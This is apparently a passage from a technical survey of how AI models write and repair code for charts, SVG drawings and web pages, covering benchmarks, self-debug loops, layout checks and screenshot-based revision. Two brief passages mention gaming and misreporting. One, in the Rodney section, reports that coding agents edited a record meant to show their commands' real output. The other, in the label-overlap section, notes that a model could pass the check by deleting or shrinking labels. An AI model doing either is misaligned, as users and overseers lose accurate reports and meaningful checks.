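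The best-known informal test requires several of those difficult things at once. In *Pelicans on a bicycle*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) gave 16 models the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". A good drawing needs wheels that meet the frame, feet that meet the pedals, and one leg on each side of the bicycle. Willison chose the subject because he likes pelicans and thought it unlikely that such a file already existed in the training data. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew two circles joined by a triangle, with a grey oval above them for the bird and a banana-shaped beak.

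As the test became famous, people suspected that AI companies were training their models for it. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, replied that asking for drawings of other animals on other vehicles would reveal such training. He added that even the best pelicans still looked laughable, so any such training was not working well.

Castillo (July 2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, ran that check systematically. He combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts and had seven models draw each one three times, for 1,008 drawings. GPT-5.6 Luna rated the animal, the vehicle and the action in each drawing from 1 to 5. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, and bicycles ranked fifth of the six vehicles.

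A low rank could just mean that pelicans and bicycles are hard to draw, so Castillo estimated how difficult each combination was across all the models, then looked for any model that did unusually well on pelicans, on bicycles or on the two combined. Of the 21 effects, only one was statistically significant on its own, a gain of 0.27 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash on bicycles. With 21 tests, chance alone would produce about one such result. The largest gain on the exact combination, 0.35 points for GLM-5.2, was also within the range of chance.

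This is fairly good evidence that no single company trained heavily for the test, but it can't exclude a small effect, because the margins of error averaged about 0.6 points either way. The method also compares each model with the average of the seven, so if all the companies had trained on pelicans equally, the combination would only look easier. It can't detect training on SVG drawing in general either, which Castillo says Google does openly. Willison (2026) praised the study as far more careful than his own spot checks.

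Castillo needed only 11 retries, so about 99% of the drawings rendered on the first attempt. But in two thirds of the bicycle pictures, the judge found a part such as the frame, seat or pedals missing or disconnected. Some models interpreted "plane" as a flat surface and drew the animal standing on one. In 25 of 168 plane pictures, a second model detected no vehicle.

The newest models draw much better pelicans. Willison, in *163 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”*, describes results from October and November 2026:

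| Model and effort setting | What worked | What was still odd |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | Good bicycle, feet on the correct sides of the frame, a wing on the handlebars | Nothing that he mentions |
| Claude Fable 5.2, extra high | Good frame, legs on the correct sides | Pouch slightly out of line with the beak |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | Sailor hat, fish in the basket | Unusual but workable bicycle |
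| Kimi K3.1 Pro, max | Good frame, feet on the pedals | Both legs on the same side |
| Mistral Large 4 preview, high | Good pouch, feet on the pedals | Both pedals in front of the frame |
| Muse Wonder, max | Decent beak, detailed background | One bar missing from the frame |
| GLM-5.4, max | Recognisable pelican | Bicycle doesn't look as if it could steer |

Most of the remaining faults are in how parts connect or which part is in front. One person noted these faults in single drawings, and another run might produce a different mistake.

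Higher effort settings often improve the drawing but cost more. At the high setting, Gemini 4 Hydrogen used about 5,300 tokens, cost 4 cents and drew a plain, flat bird. At the extra-high setting, it used about 31,500 tokens, cost 24 cents and drew a bird as good as those of the more expensive Gemini 4 Neon. However, Claude Fable 5.2 returned no picture at its maximum setting because it used all 128,000 tokens of its limit on reasoning.

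### Which requests succeed without feedback

First attempts seem to go best when the parts of the picture don't depend closely on one another. Castillo's judge gave one of the two lowest vehicle ratings to 5% of the bicycles but to none of the boats, scooters or skateboards, which have fewer parts to connect. In turtle graphics, the hardest figures were spirals, in which every line depends on the one before. Figures that combined several operations, such as rotating and scaling a shape, were not consistently harder than those that used only one.

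Errors add up over panels as they do over the steps of a trace, even when the panels are independent. If each panel has a 95% chance of being correct, a grid of nine will be completely correct only about 63% of the time, and crowding between panels can lower that further. Someone who needs nine charts may get better first drafts by asking for them separately.

It also helps if the exact numbers come from a file, a formula or the request itself. Matplotlib works out the height of a bar from the data, and Python can divide 360 by 12, but a model that copies a spiral or an animation has to estimate the numbers from what it sees. Stating an exception in words, such as "make the third card 20% wider than the others", is safer because the model doesn't have to judge the width by eye, though Nguyen and colleagues didn't test such instructions. Ambiguous words are also worth replacing, for example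 "plane" with "aeroplane".

The results for plotnine and the altered cards suggest that models do better with common tools and conventional designs. These conclusions come from comparing tests that used different models and scores, and no single study varied all of these properties separately. On this evidence, a current model may well draw a single bar chart correctly on the first attempt, apart from details such as crowded labels, if it uses matplotlib and a clean data file. A grid of mixed charts or a page with moving parts will more often need a second attempt.

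## Running the code and repairing it from errors and measurements

The easiest way to improve a first attempt is to run the program and send any text output back to the model. This doesn't require looking at the picture, so it also works with text-only models.

### The self-debug loop

Suppose the model decides to slant the month names on the sales chart and writes `plt.xticks(rotate=45)`. Matplotlib's name for this setting is `rotation`, so the script stops with an error:

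```
AttributeError: Text.set() got an unexpected keyword argument 'rotate'
```

In a *self-debug* loop, the software around the model responds as follows:

1. It runs the code, with a time limit in case the code never finishes.
2. If the code fails, it captures the error message, which usually names the line at fault.
3. It sends the model the original request, the failed code and the message.
4. The model rewrites the program, and the software runs the new version.
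5. The loop ends when a program runs and produces an image, or after a set number of rounds, often three.

In step 4, models tend to replace unchanged code with a comment such as "# unchanged", so the repair prompt in *ChartRevise* (2026), a dataset of chart edits, tells the model to write out every line of the program. The prompt also warns the model not to undo the original edit while fixing the error. For web applications, *UI2App* (2026) uses the same loop with messages from the application's build tools.

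The loop returns a program to the model only if it raises an error. The original twelve-month script runs without one, so the loop never returns it to have its overlapping labels fixed. The loop can also miss a blank image. *PlotCraft*, Zhang and colleagues' test of complex figures, includes a GPT-5 script that turned on matplotlib's automatic layout, then added a legend for the whole figure, and produced an empty image. A sensible loop therefore also checks that the image contains more than one colour.

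### VisCoder and VisCoder2

Two projects from 2025 measured how much self-debug helps with drawing code. In *VisCoder*, Ni, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, on about 200,000 examples. They collected Python programs from public sources and had GPT-4o-mini extract the plotting code from many of them and make up data where the original was missing. They ran each resulting program and kept about 155,000 that produced an image. GPT-4o then used the code and image to write a request that the code would answer. The other 45,000 examples are conversations in which a model corrects faulty code, mostly unrelated to plotting.

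The test was PandasPlotBench, which has 175 simple charts in each of three Python libraries, including Plotly (for interactive charts). The table gives execution pass rates before and after up to three rounds of self-debugging.

| Model | Matplotlib | Seaborn | Plotly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.9% → 99.4% | 83.4% → 92.6% | 77.7% → 97.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.6% → 97.7% | 62.3% → 72.0% | 69.1% → 97.7% |
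| VisCoder-7B | 87.4% → 91.4% | 76.6% → 90.3% | 74.3% → 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, untrained | 78.3% → 83.4% | 68.6% → 86.3% | 48.0% → 71.4% |

The repair loop brought GPT-4o-mini up to GPT-4o's pass rate on Plotly, but a model judge scored its charts lower for following the request, with an average of 71 out of 100 compared with 84 for GPT-4o's.

Ni, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *VisCoder2*, extended the work to twelve languages and 679,000 training examples, of which 66,000 are correction conversations. They also discarded programs whose images were nearly a single colour or smaller than 10 kilobytes. Their benchmark, VisPlotBench, has 888 tasks in eight languages:

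| Language | What it draws | Tasks | GPT-4.1 | VisCoder2-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Plots | 196 | 64.3% → 84.2% | 65.3% → 81.6% |
| Vega-Lite | Charts | 129 | 84.5% → 96.1% | 94.6% → 96.1% |
| Mermaid | Flowcharts and other diagrams | 131 | 68.7% → 93.9% | 87.0% → 90.1% |
| HTML | Charts in a web page | 108 | 89.8% → 97.2% | 91.7% → 93.5% |
| SVG | Drawings | 65 | 95.4% → 96.9% | 81.5% → 86.2% |
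| LaTeX | Plots in typeset documents | 112 | 31.3% → 66.1% | 42.9% → 61.6% |
| LilyPond | Sheet music | 55 | 43.6% → 63.6% | 56.4% → 69.1% |
| Asymptote | Geometric figures | 92 | 21.7% → 46.7% | 58.7% → 71.7% |
| All | | 888 | 63.4% → 82.4% | 73.1% → 82.4% |

VisCoder2 did better than GPT-4.1 on the first attempt, but GPT-4.1 caught up through repair. Ni and colleagues credit the correction conversations with teaching models to recover from errors, but their comparison gives this only weak support. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on those conversations alone gained 7.9 points from self-debug, while the same model without this training gained 7.8. Training on the conversations raised the pass rate by about four points with or without self-debug.

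### Which errors the loop repairs

The Python failures in VisPlotBench show which messages the two models could use:

| What went wrong | GPT-4.1 | VisCoder2-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The code uses a function or setting that doesn't exist (AttributeError) | 17 → 8 | 15 → 10 |
| The code passes the wrong kind or number of inputs (TypeError) | 20 → 14 | 13 → 3 |
| An input has the right type but an unusable value (ValueError) | 20 → 1 | 19 → 8 |
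| The program ran past the time limit | 7 → 6 | 9 → 9 |
| All errors, including other types | 70 → 31 | 68 → 36 |

Repair hardly reduced timeouts, probably because the error message shows only that something interrupted the program. The harder cases in the other languages are similar, since error messages from LilyPond and Asymptote are often too general to show where the fault is.

The evidence on value errors is less clear. In the earlier VisCoder study, the 7-billion-parameter model still had 23 of its 29 value errors with Plotly after three rounds of repair. Ni and colleagues explain that such errors often come from lists of different lengths or a wrong assumption about the data, and that the model retries without looking at the data again. Yet GPT-4.1 repaired 19 of its 20 value errors in VisPlotBench, so a stronger model can sometimes work out the cause from the error message alone.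 A weaker model may do better if the script also prints the column names and the number of rows when it fails.

### How many rounds to allow

If *p* is the pass rate at the first attempt and each round repairs a share *q* of the remaining failures, the pass rate after *k* rounds is

P_k = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^*k*.

In practice *q* falls from round to round because the easy errors are fixed first. GPT-4.1's Python failures fell from 70 to 49, then 36, then 31, so the three rounds repaired 30%, 27% and 14% of the remaining failures. At a steady 30%, only 24 would have remained. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports the same pattern in general programming, where the first repair round brought the largest gain for all seven models and the first two rounds brought most of the total gain.

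A second attempt might succeed even without the error message, because the model writes something different. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested this with small code models. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters solved more problems by starting afresh each time than by repairing their code, and at 7 billion there was no clear difference. Showing the two smaller models their own failed program lowered their pass rates by six or seven points compared with a fresh start, and the content of the feedback made no detectable difference.

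*Feedback Over Form* (2026) seems to contradict this, since execution feedback raised the number of problems a 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved from about 77 to 94 out of 164. But that result compares the repair loop with a single attempt, so part of the gain could come from trying again. Neither study tested charts or large models. Still, if two repairs have failed, trying a fresh start takes little effort.

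### Results from 2026

*PrismaCoder* (2026) reports pass rates on VisPlotBench of 79.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 73.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, apparently at the first attempt. These figures give each language equal weight. Averaged the same way, GPT-4.1's results from 2025 are 62% before self-debug and 81% after it. With three chances to repair its code, GPT-4.1 therefore did about as well as the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro did without them. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-4.1, scored 68% in the 2026 tests, which suggests that the set-up was a little easier.

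Coding agents run their own code and fix errors as they go. *VisCodeBench* (Nguyen, Elton and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 2,672 chart requests based on course notebooks, research papers and the website Our World in Data. Codex with GPT-5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 produced a chart almost every time. GPT-5 completed all of the Our World in Data requests in Codex but only 79% of them in LIDA, an older charting system. LIDA also prompts the model differently, so repair alone may not explain the gap. According to *Raiven* (2026), code from general-purpose models usually ran for ordinary charts but still often crashed or showed nothing for scientific visualisations.

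### SVG drawings that run but do not match

GPT-4.1 almost always wrote a valid SVG file, but a valid file can still be a poor match for the reference image. After self-debug, *VisCoder2* reports a pass rate of 95.4% in its text and 96.9% in its main tables, a difference of one drawing out of 65. The average score was 93 out of 100 for following the request, but only 45 for visual similarity to the reference image.

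Self-debug could hardly have raised the low visual score, because only three of the 65 drawings failed at first and the loop did not revise the other 62. Ni and colleagues add that text feedback cannot reveal layout faults. They attribute the low score largely to details of the rendering library.

The library seems the weakest explanation. If the same program rendered both the reference and the model's file, its quirks would affect both. A circle also looks much the same in any SVG viewer.

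The gap between the task and visual scores probably comes more from how they are measured. The judge for the visual score compares the model's picture with the reference and is told to ignore colour, while the judge for the task score sees only the model's picture and the description. A description such as "a house with a red roof and a tree beside it" fits thousands of drawings, most of which don't look much like the reference. The gap is much smaller where a data file determines the positions. GPT-4.1 had a task score of 76 and a visual score of 66 in Python, and 74 and 64 in Vega-Lite.

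The score also depends on the model. Under the same judge, Qwen2.5-Coder scored 23 for visual match with 7 billion parameters and 34 with 32 billion, while GPT-4.1 scored 45. To separate the effect of the model from that of the measure, a skilled person could draw from the same descriptions. If that person also scored about 50, most of the shortfall would come from the measure.

### Measurements as text

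Execution feedback can include much more than errors. After a browser has laid out a page, a script can ask it for the box around any element, as the distances in pixels of its left, right, top and bottom edges. Matplotlib gives the same information for each label once it has drawn the figure. For two boxes with edges *l*, *r*, *t* and *b*, where *t* and *b* increase down the page, the width and height of the shared area are

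*w* = min(*r*₁, *r*₂) − max(*l*₁, *l*₂)
*h* = min(*b*₁, *b*₂) − max(*t*₁, *t*₂).

The boxes overlap if both numbers are positive. Overflow is even simpler to detect. On a phone screen 390 pixels wide, a 400-pixel card that starts at the left edge has its right edge at 400, so it extends 10 pixels past the screen.

Some overlaps are intentional, such as a button's label inside the button. *AeSlides* (2026), which checks slides written in HTML, therefore ignores overlaps between an element and anything that contains it. It reports other overlaps, as well as elements that extend outside their container or off the slide. *DiagramIR* (2025), a checker for mathematical diagrams, reports overlapping text only if the overlap covers more than 5% of the smaller text box. A box can also be larger than its visible content. In *SLIDEFORGE* (2026), an agent for editing slides, a bullet list's box may extend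 over a photograph even though the words stop well before it, so a model has to decide which element actually occupies the shared area.

Some systems turn the measurements into a score. *ChartAnno* (2026) gives a model judge the amount of overlapping and off-canvas text as evidence. *AesCode* (2026) multiplies its text score by two factors. The first is the average visible share of the text boxes. The second is the area the boxes cover together divided by the sum of their separate areas. If two equal boxes overlap by half, they cover 1.5 times the area of one, so the second factor is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75.

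Measuring the layout catches faults that reading the code misses. *PrismaCoder* describes a web page that passed all five checks of its source, including those for the right colours and the right text in the footer. In the browser, the footer sat in the middle of the page and covered part of a button. Comparing the bounding boxes of the footer and the button would have revealed this without a screenshot.

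### Repairing the twelve labels

Unrotated month names are a typical fault. When Wu and colleagues planted errors in charts to test model judges, long horizontal labels were one of the common model mistakes they imitated. *FigMirror* (2026), a system that redraws scientific figures, tells its agent to draw the figure, read the box of every annotation and tick label, and confirm that none of them intersect. The following test does this for the month names. It goes just before the line that saves the sales chart:

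```python
from itertools import combinations

fig, ax = plt.gcf(), plt.gca()

def check_labels():
    fig.canvas.draw()    # gives every label its final position
    boxes = {t.get_text(): t.get_window_extent()
             for t in ax.get_xticklabels()}
    for (a, p), (b, q) in combinations(boxes.items(), 2):
        width = min(p.x1, q.x1) - max(p.x0, q.x0)
        height = min(p.y1, q.y1) - max(p.y0, q.y0)
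        if width > 0 and height > 0:
            print(a, "overlaps", b)
    for name, p in boxes.items():
        if (p.x0 < 0 or p.y0 < 0 or
                p.x1 > fig.bbox.x1 or p.y1 > fig.bbox.y1):
            print(name, "runs off the figure")

check_labels()
```

Going by the letter widths of the default font, the output is:

```
January overlaps February
February overlaps March
August overlaps September
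September overlaps October
October overlaps November
November overlaps December
```

The software can return these lines to the model exactly as it would return an error message. The obvious repair is to turn the labels upright:

```python
ax.tick_params(axis="x", labelrotation=90)
check_labels()
```

Each label is now only about 14 pixels wide, in a slot of 38, so the overlaps are gone. But the test finds a new fault:

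```
January runs off the figure
February runs off the figure
August runs off the figure
September runs off the figure
October runs off the figure
November runs off the figure
December runs off the figure
```

By default there are 53 pixels below the axes, and the tick marks and the gap beneath them take up 10. That leaves 43 pixels for each name, but "September" is about 76 pixels long. The rotated names read from bottom to top, so a script that only rotated them would save a chart with the beginnings of seven names cut off. Adding `fig.tight_layout()` fixes this by shrinking the axes to make room for the labels, and the next call to `check_labels()` prints nothing.

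Many people prefer to slant the labels by 45 degrees, which is easier to read, but the test would then raise false alarms. Matplotlib reports an upright box around each slanted word, about 63 pixels wide for "September" and 48 for "October". The centres are 38 pixels apart, so the boxes overlap even though the slanted words run parallel and never touch. A model that relied on the test would keep repairing a chart that was already correct.

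The model can also easily pass the overlap test by deleting the month names or shrinking them until nobody can read them. A second check should therefore confirm that all twelve names are still there and that the type is at least, say, 8 points.

### Layout checks in a design tool

In *Editable Visual Design*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) use such checks in a system that makes posters and infographics. A coding agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, writes the page in HTML and CSS, and an image generator supplies illustrations and backgrounds. The system loads the page in a browser without a visible window and applies fixed rules to detect elements that overflow their bounds, images or other files that fail to load, and a malformed page structure. A vision-language model then reviews a screenshot. The agent makes small changes to the code in response, usually over one or two rounds.

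Each page has a fixed size in pixels, and its layout is not allowed to depend on the window size, so one set of measurements is enough. An ordinary website needs a separate check at each width that matters.

Ye and colleagues show two complete runs. In a field guide with 120 separate layers, the review found layout faults and the agent repaired them. A travel poster with six layers passed without changes. Ye and colleagues report examples instead of scores, so readers can't tell how many faults the rules caught and how many only the visual review caught. All their examples are single pages, and they expect longer documents to be harder.

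### Faults that measurements miss

A pie chart of the twelve months would pass the test for overlapping axis labels because it has no axis labels. A script can count the bars in a bar chart, but only if someone thought to include that check.

Other charts pass every test above but still look bad. The vertical month names make readers tilt their heads, and three-letter abbreviations would look better. Text can also have a valid box but be invisible, for example when it is white on a white background or lies behind a thick line. *FigMirror* therefore has its agent compare the text boxes with the rendered image to find words that plotted marks cover.

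Wrong data is the most serious fault that layout checks miss. If the script plots average sales instead of totals, every label can still be in the right place. In Nguyen and colleagues' *VisCodeBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a chart for practically every request, but the plotted values often differed from the reference. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, their average similarity was only 0.81 on the research charts and 0.69 on those from Our World in Data. The average for research charts was 0.73 when the data needed preparation first and 0.86 when they were ready to plot. Vague requests may explain some of the shortfall, since GPT-5 did better on two of the three sets when a model had written more explicit requests.

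## Looking at the rendered image and revising

Layout checks miss some faults that are obvious in the picture, such as the awkward upright month names. A coding agent can look for such faults itself if its model and tools support images.

### How an agent sees its own page

A plotting script already saves an image, so the agent only has to open `sales.png`. For a web page, it starts a browser without a window, loads the page, saves a screenshot and opens it. The image becomes part of the model's input, alongside the code. The model edits the code, takes a new screenshot and repeats the process.

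Willison (2026) describes a session from February in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checked new pages and a changed menu in Datasette, a tool for publishing data. The agent controlled Chrome through Rodney, a command-line program that Willison wrote for coding agents. The commands were roughly these:

```
rodney start
rodney open "http://localhost:8765/"
rodney click "details.nav-menu summary"
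sleep 0.5
rodney screenshot /tmp/menu.png
```

The half-second pause presumably gives the menu time to open. Claude then read `/tmp/menu.png`, noted that the menu now contained only "Debug" and "Log out", found nothing to repair, and went on to the remaining tests.

Willison's prompt told Claude to "look at screenshots from it and check you think they look OK". Willison explains in *Agentic manual testing* that the word "screenshots" reminds the agent that it can judge the page with its own vision. The desktop app also displays each image that Claude opens, so the user can confirm that it looked. This is worth confirming because agents sometimes directly edited a document that was supposed to record the real output of their commands, as Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they’ve built*.

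Each screenshot shows only one state of the page, so the agent has to click to see what is in a closed menu and scroll to see the bottom of a long page.

### Drawing with and without sight

Zhou and colleagues measured how much seeing the rendered image helps with revision. Their AgentDrawBench has 200 drawing requests from four earlier benchmarks. They fall into seven families, including photographic scenes, people and animals, products, illustrations and diagrams. Each request has a checklist of questions about the objects, counts, positions and wording it asks for. A vision-language model answers the questions, and Zhou and colleagues call the share of "yes" answers structural fidelity.

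GPT-6 Astra drew each picture by writing JavaScript programs for a canvas that kept its contents from one program to the next. In one setting, the model received only the text results of running its programs. In the other, it also received the current picture after each turn. It scored 83.0% without the picture and 85.6% with it, which is about 15% fewer failures.

The blind score may be this high partly because the model can measure as it draws. In one run, the model was asked for a mock social media post with an exact headline. It calculated the headline's width in two sets of fonts (583.8 and 581.2 pixels) before drawing it. That model could also see its canvas, but such measurements come back as text, so a blind model can use them too. Zhou and colleagues observed the same kind of measuring throughout the canvas drawings.

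They also tested whether more looking would help. They gave the model four times the token budget, with up to 48 responses instead of 12. If it declared the picture finished too early, the software told it to keep refining. The checklist score rose to 86.8%. A model judge then compared the longer runs with the standard ones in both orders. With *W* wins, *T* ties and *L* losses, the win rate is

(*W* + ½*T*) / (*W* + *T* + *L*),

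and the longer runs scored 50.5%. Over 200 pictures, that is equivalent to 101 wins and 99 losses.

The checklist may miss some of the improvement that comes from letting a model see its rendered drawing. For a tiger coming through a gap in a brick wall, the checklist can cover whether the tiger and the wall are there, but a badly drawn tiger still passes. GPT-6 Astra's canvas drawings passed 85.8% of the checks, compared with 68.8% for pictures from OpenAI's older image generator GPT-image-1. Yet a judge that compared the two preferred the canvas drawings only 15% of the time for anatomy, 18% for lighting and 13% for materials. Zhou and colleagues used only the checklist to compare drawings made with and without seeing the rendered image, so the 2.6-point difference would not reflect a gain in how convincing the pictures look.

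The average also covers very different requests. When the model could see the rendered image, it passed 94.6% of the checks on designs and diagrams and 76.5% of those on scenes, so designs and diagrams had little room left to improve. A second look is therefore likely to help less with a diagram than with a landscape, though the landscape will probably look unconvincing with or without revision.

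### Looking at the original and watching the copy move

An agent that copies a design can look at the original and at its own page. *AnimWeb-Bench*, the test of animated web pages, tested the effect of each separately with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex first received the recording of the original page and could process it in any way. Its copies scored lower on seven of the eight measures than those GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in a single pass.

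This may be because Codex, according to the logs, often tiled frames from the video into contact sheets, for example nine to an image, and worked from those. If a nine-frame sheet is no larger than one original frame, each frame shrinks to a third of its width and height, and letters 18 pixels high shrink to 6. In the log printed in the benchmark's paper, Codex also returned its first page without viewing it.

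Two changes to the set-up produced these relative gains:

| Change | Still appearance | Animation |
|---|---|---|
| Codex must also inspect each extracted frame at full size | +7.3% to +22.0% | +11.6% to +15.6% |
| Codex can also record its own page, compare and revise | −0.3% to +2.5% | +4.0% to +7.0% |

Seeing the original more clearly helped in every case, and more than seeing the copy did. Once Codex had seen the original's frames properly, feedback from its own page hardly changed the still appearance. That feedback did improve the motion, probably because timing mistakes are much easier to see in a recording than in code. Even so, the gain is small in absolute terms, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.36 out of 1 for position in a single pass and 7% of that is about 0.025.

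The instruction to inspect full-size frames came from studying Codex's mistakes on these same pages, so it may help less elsewhere. Still, an agent that misreads the design will check its page against that misreading, and a user can prevent some of this by telling it to open the design at full size before it writes anything.

### What each round costs

Most users have no design to copy, only a request in words. Sansford and colleagues tested their critic loop, in which a vision-language model lists the faults in a screenshot and the code-writing model fixes them, on 600 real requests for web pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was always the critic. Three models wrote the code, and the smallest was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. A judge gave each page four marks from 1 to 10, two based on the screenshot and two on the code, and the table shows their average:

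| Version | Qwen 14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Total tokens, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 5.24 | 7.44 | 7.58 | 6,446 |
| After round 1 | 5.56 | 7.71 | 7.96 | 37,642 |
| After round 2 | 5.64 | 7.82 | 8.02 | 80,472 |
| After round 3 | 5.69 | 7.86 | 8.05 | 131,550 |
| Best version of each page | 6.17 | 8.16 | 8.40 | 73,215 |

The first round of revision produced 63% to 81% of the gain from all three, depending on the model, and used the fewest tokens. For Sonnet 4.5, it added 0.37 points using about 31,000 tokens, while the third added 0.03 points using about 51,000. The first round's gain per token was roughly 23 times the third's. Three rounds used about 20 times as many tokens as the first draft alone.

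Sansford and colleagues emphasise the gains in the last row, 17.8% for the Qwen model and 10.8% for Sonnet 4.5. These are probably too high, because the same judge picked the best version and supplied the final score. Suppose all four versions of a page were equally good and the judge's scores scattered around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest of the four scores would still average about 0.3 points above the true value, which is close to the difference between the last two rows for Sonnet 4.5. The best version was a revision for 86% of Sonnet 4.5's pages, but chance alone would give 75%, since three of the four versions are revisions. The token count in the last row also seems to leave out any rounds after the best version, although the loop has to finish all three rounds to identify it.

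Keeping the best version still makes sense because some revisions make a page worse. But the judge agreed with a clear human preference in only 69.5% of 200 comparisons and chose the page people liked less in 22%, so it will sometimes keep the wrong version.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from seeing the rendered image. When the researchers asked the Qwen model to improve its code without any criticism, its score rose by only 1.5%, compared with 6.2% after one round of the loop. But the critic was a much stronger model than Qwen, so its advice might have helped even if it had only read the code. Sonnet 4.5 avoided that problem by criticising its own pages, and it still gained 4.9% in the first round. However, its pages already looked good at the first attempt, and about two thirds of its gain over three rounds came from the two marks for code. For Qwen, almost 90% of the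 gain came from the two marks for appearance.

The loop can also supply training examples. Sansford and colleagues ran it on 1,200 other requests, kept the best version of each page and trained the Qwen model to write such pages directly. They used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The trained model scored 5.47 in a single pass, using about as many tokens as before. Without a critic or a screenshot, it kept about a quarter of the loop's gain when the best version of each page is counted, or half of the loop's gain after three rounds.

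### Revisions that undo earlier work

A model that revises a page usually rewrites code that was partly right. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *FRONTALK*, measured how much gets lost. Their benchmark contains 100 conversations in which a simulated user asks for a website and then for nine further changes. An agent that clicks through the site checks 3,676 test cases, such as whether each comment has a "Like" button. The forgetting rate is

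F = 1 − (Σ *e*_t) / (Σ *p*_t),

where *p*_t is the number of tests for request *t* that passed just after the model carried it out, *e*_t is the number that still passed at the end, and the sums cover the first nine requests. If 100 tests passed at the time and 79 still pass at the end, the rate is 21%.

When instructions were given as text, the forgetting rate was 21.4% for GPT-4o, 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Forgetting typically happened when several requests affected the same code. A user might ask for one button in a section and later for another, and the model would replace the first button instead of adding a second. All these models are from 2025 or earlier.

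Wu and colleagues' remedy, AceCoder, has an agent open the new site after every turn and check all the requests so far. The model then regenerates the code with the list of problems in hand. GPT-4o's results show which part of this matters:

| Method | Tests passed at the end | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 56.0% | 21.4% |
| Repeat all earlier requests each turn | 62.3% | 6.3% |
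| Check the site for the latest request only | 61.2% | 16.1% |
| Check all requests without opening the site | 58.8% | −0.8% |
| Check all requests on the site | 65.3% | 0.4% |

(A rate below zero means that some features that failed at first worked by the end.) A list of the old requests prevented most of the forgetting, even when nobody opened the site. Opening it raised the number of features that worked. The list's effect is another reason to tell an agent what must stay the same when asking for a repair. The remedy did much less when the user gave instructions as sketches, lowering GPT-4o's forgetting rate only from 8.0% to 7.2%.

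Repairs to appearance have the same side effects. A change to one line of code can move or restyle parts of the page that were already right, which *Rubrics as Visual-Repair Context for Self-Evolving UI-to-Code Generation* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls *visual repair coupling*. In the paper's example, a model trying to correct a grey bar at the bottom of a page also changed the scale of the page, the length of the bar and the background of another box.

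### Why strong first drafts gain less

Xiong and colleagues had models copy web pages from screenshots, then compare their own render with the original and revise it ten times. GPT-5.2 scored the copies from 0 to 100. These are the results on the 484 ordinary pages of Design2Code:

| Model | First draft | After 10 rounds | After 10 rounds, one chosen fault at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9 | 85.8 | 87.8 |
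| GPT-5.2 | 86.4 | 83.9 | 87.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.3 | 73.6 | 75.0 |

The two strongest models made their pages worse, and the weakest model improved its pages the most. On a harder set of real pages, where the first drafts were weaker, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 ended with pages slightly better than their first drafts.

Simple arithmetic can produce both patterns. Suppose a share *s* of the pages has a fault, a round of revision repairs a faulty page with probability *a*, and it damages a correct page with probability *b*. After one round, the faulty share is

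*s*′ = *s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*b*,

which is lower than before only if *s* is greater than *b* / (*a* + *b*). With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.1, the limit is 20%. A weak model that starts with 60% faulty pages improves to 40%, 30% and 25% over three rounds. A strong model that starts with 10% gets worse, to 15%, 17.5% and almost 19%. These probabilities are invented, and real models differ in both, but any loop that revises every page will have such a limit.

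The last column of the table shows one way to lower *b*. In each round, the model lists several faults, picks the most important one and repairs only that. It also keeps a list of the faults it has already worked on. All five models' final versions scored higher than their first drafts, though the strong models gained about one point.

*When Visual Critique Helps and Hurts* (Yang, 2026) examines individual failures in chart revision. The critic first describes the figure and says which requirements it meets, then gives instructions for changing the code. Among 30 charts chosen for close study, 17 got worse. Yang attributes 13 of these to excessive or badly executed edits and three to misreading of the image. In one case, the revision spoiled histograms that were already close to the request. The successful repairs were to charts with a serious fault, such as stacked bars that didn't match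 the data table.

Letting the critic leave good charts alone lowered the overall average by 1.5 points when Yang tried it on the same 30 charts. The score of the easy charts that revision had damaged rose from 76.3 to 79.1, but the score of the hard charts that it had helped fell from 74.8 to 63.4. The critic had approved some charts that looked plausible but were wrong. It may be safer to make the revision, keep both versions and compare them, since the damage from an unnecessary edit is then visible.

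### When the model cannot see what is wrong

A weak first draft leaves plenty to repair, but the model has to notice the faults. In *Vision2Code*, models wrote code to reproduce pictures, then had three chances to improve the result after seeing their own render. Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 1.60 to 1.63, and GPT-5.4 Mini's fell from 3.85 to 3.81. The suggested reason is that, without an outside check, the models kept adjusting a structure that was wrong from the start.

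In *Rendering-in-the-Loop* (2026), the same small Qwen model did better at building interactive web pages when a separate model criticised the page over three rounds. Without feedback from the browser, including screenshots, the visual score fell from 58.1 to 54.3. The score for whether the interactions worked barely changed, which makes sense because a screenshot of a button doesn't show what happens after a click.

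In *Coding with Eyes* (2026), one agent finds the faults in a graphical program and another repairs them. Giving the repairing agent a screenshot of the fault along with the written description raised the share of tasks solved only from 27.6% to 28.3%. A good description may be nearly enough, so a text-only model could do the repairs if another model inspects the screenshots.

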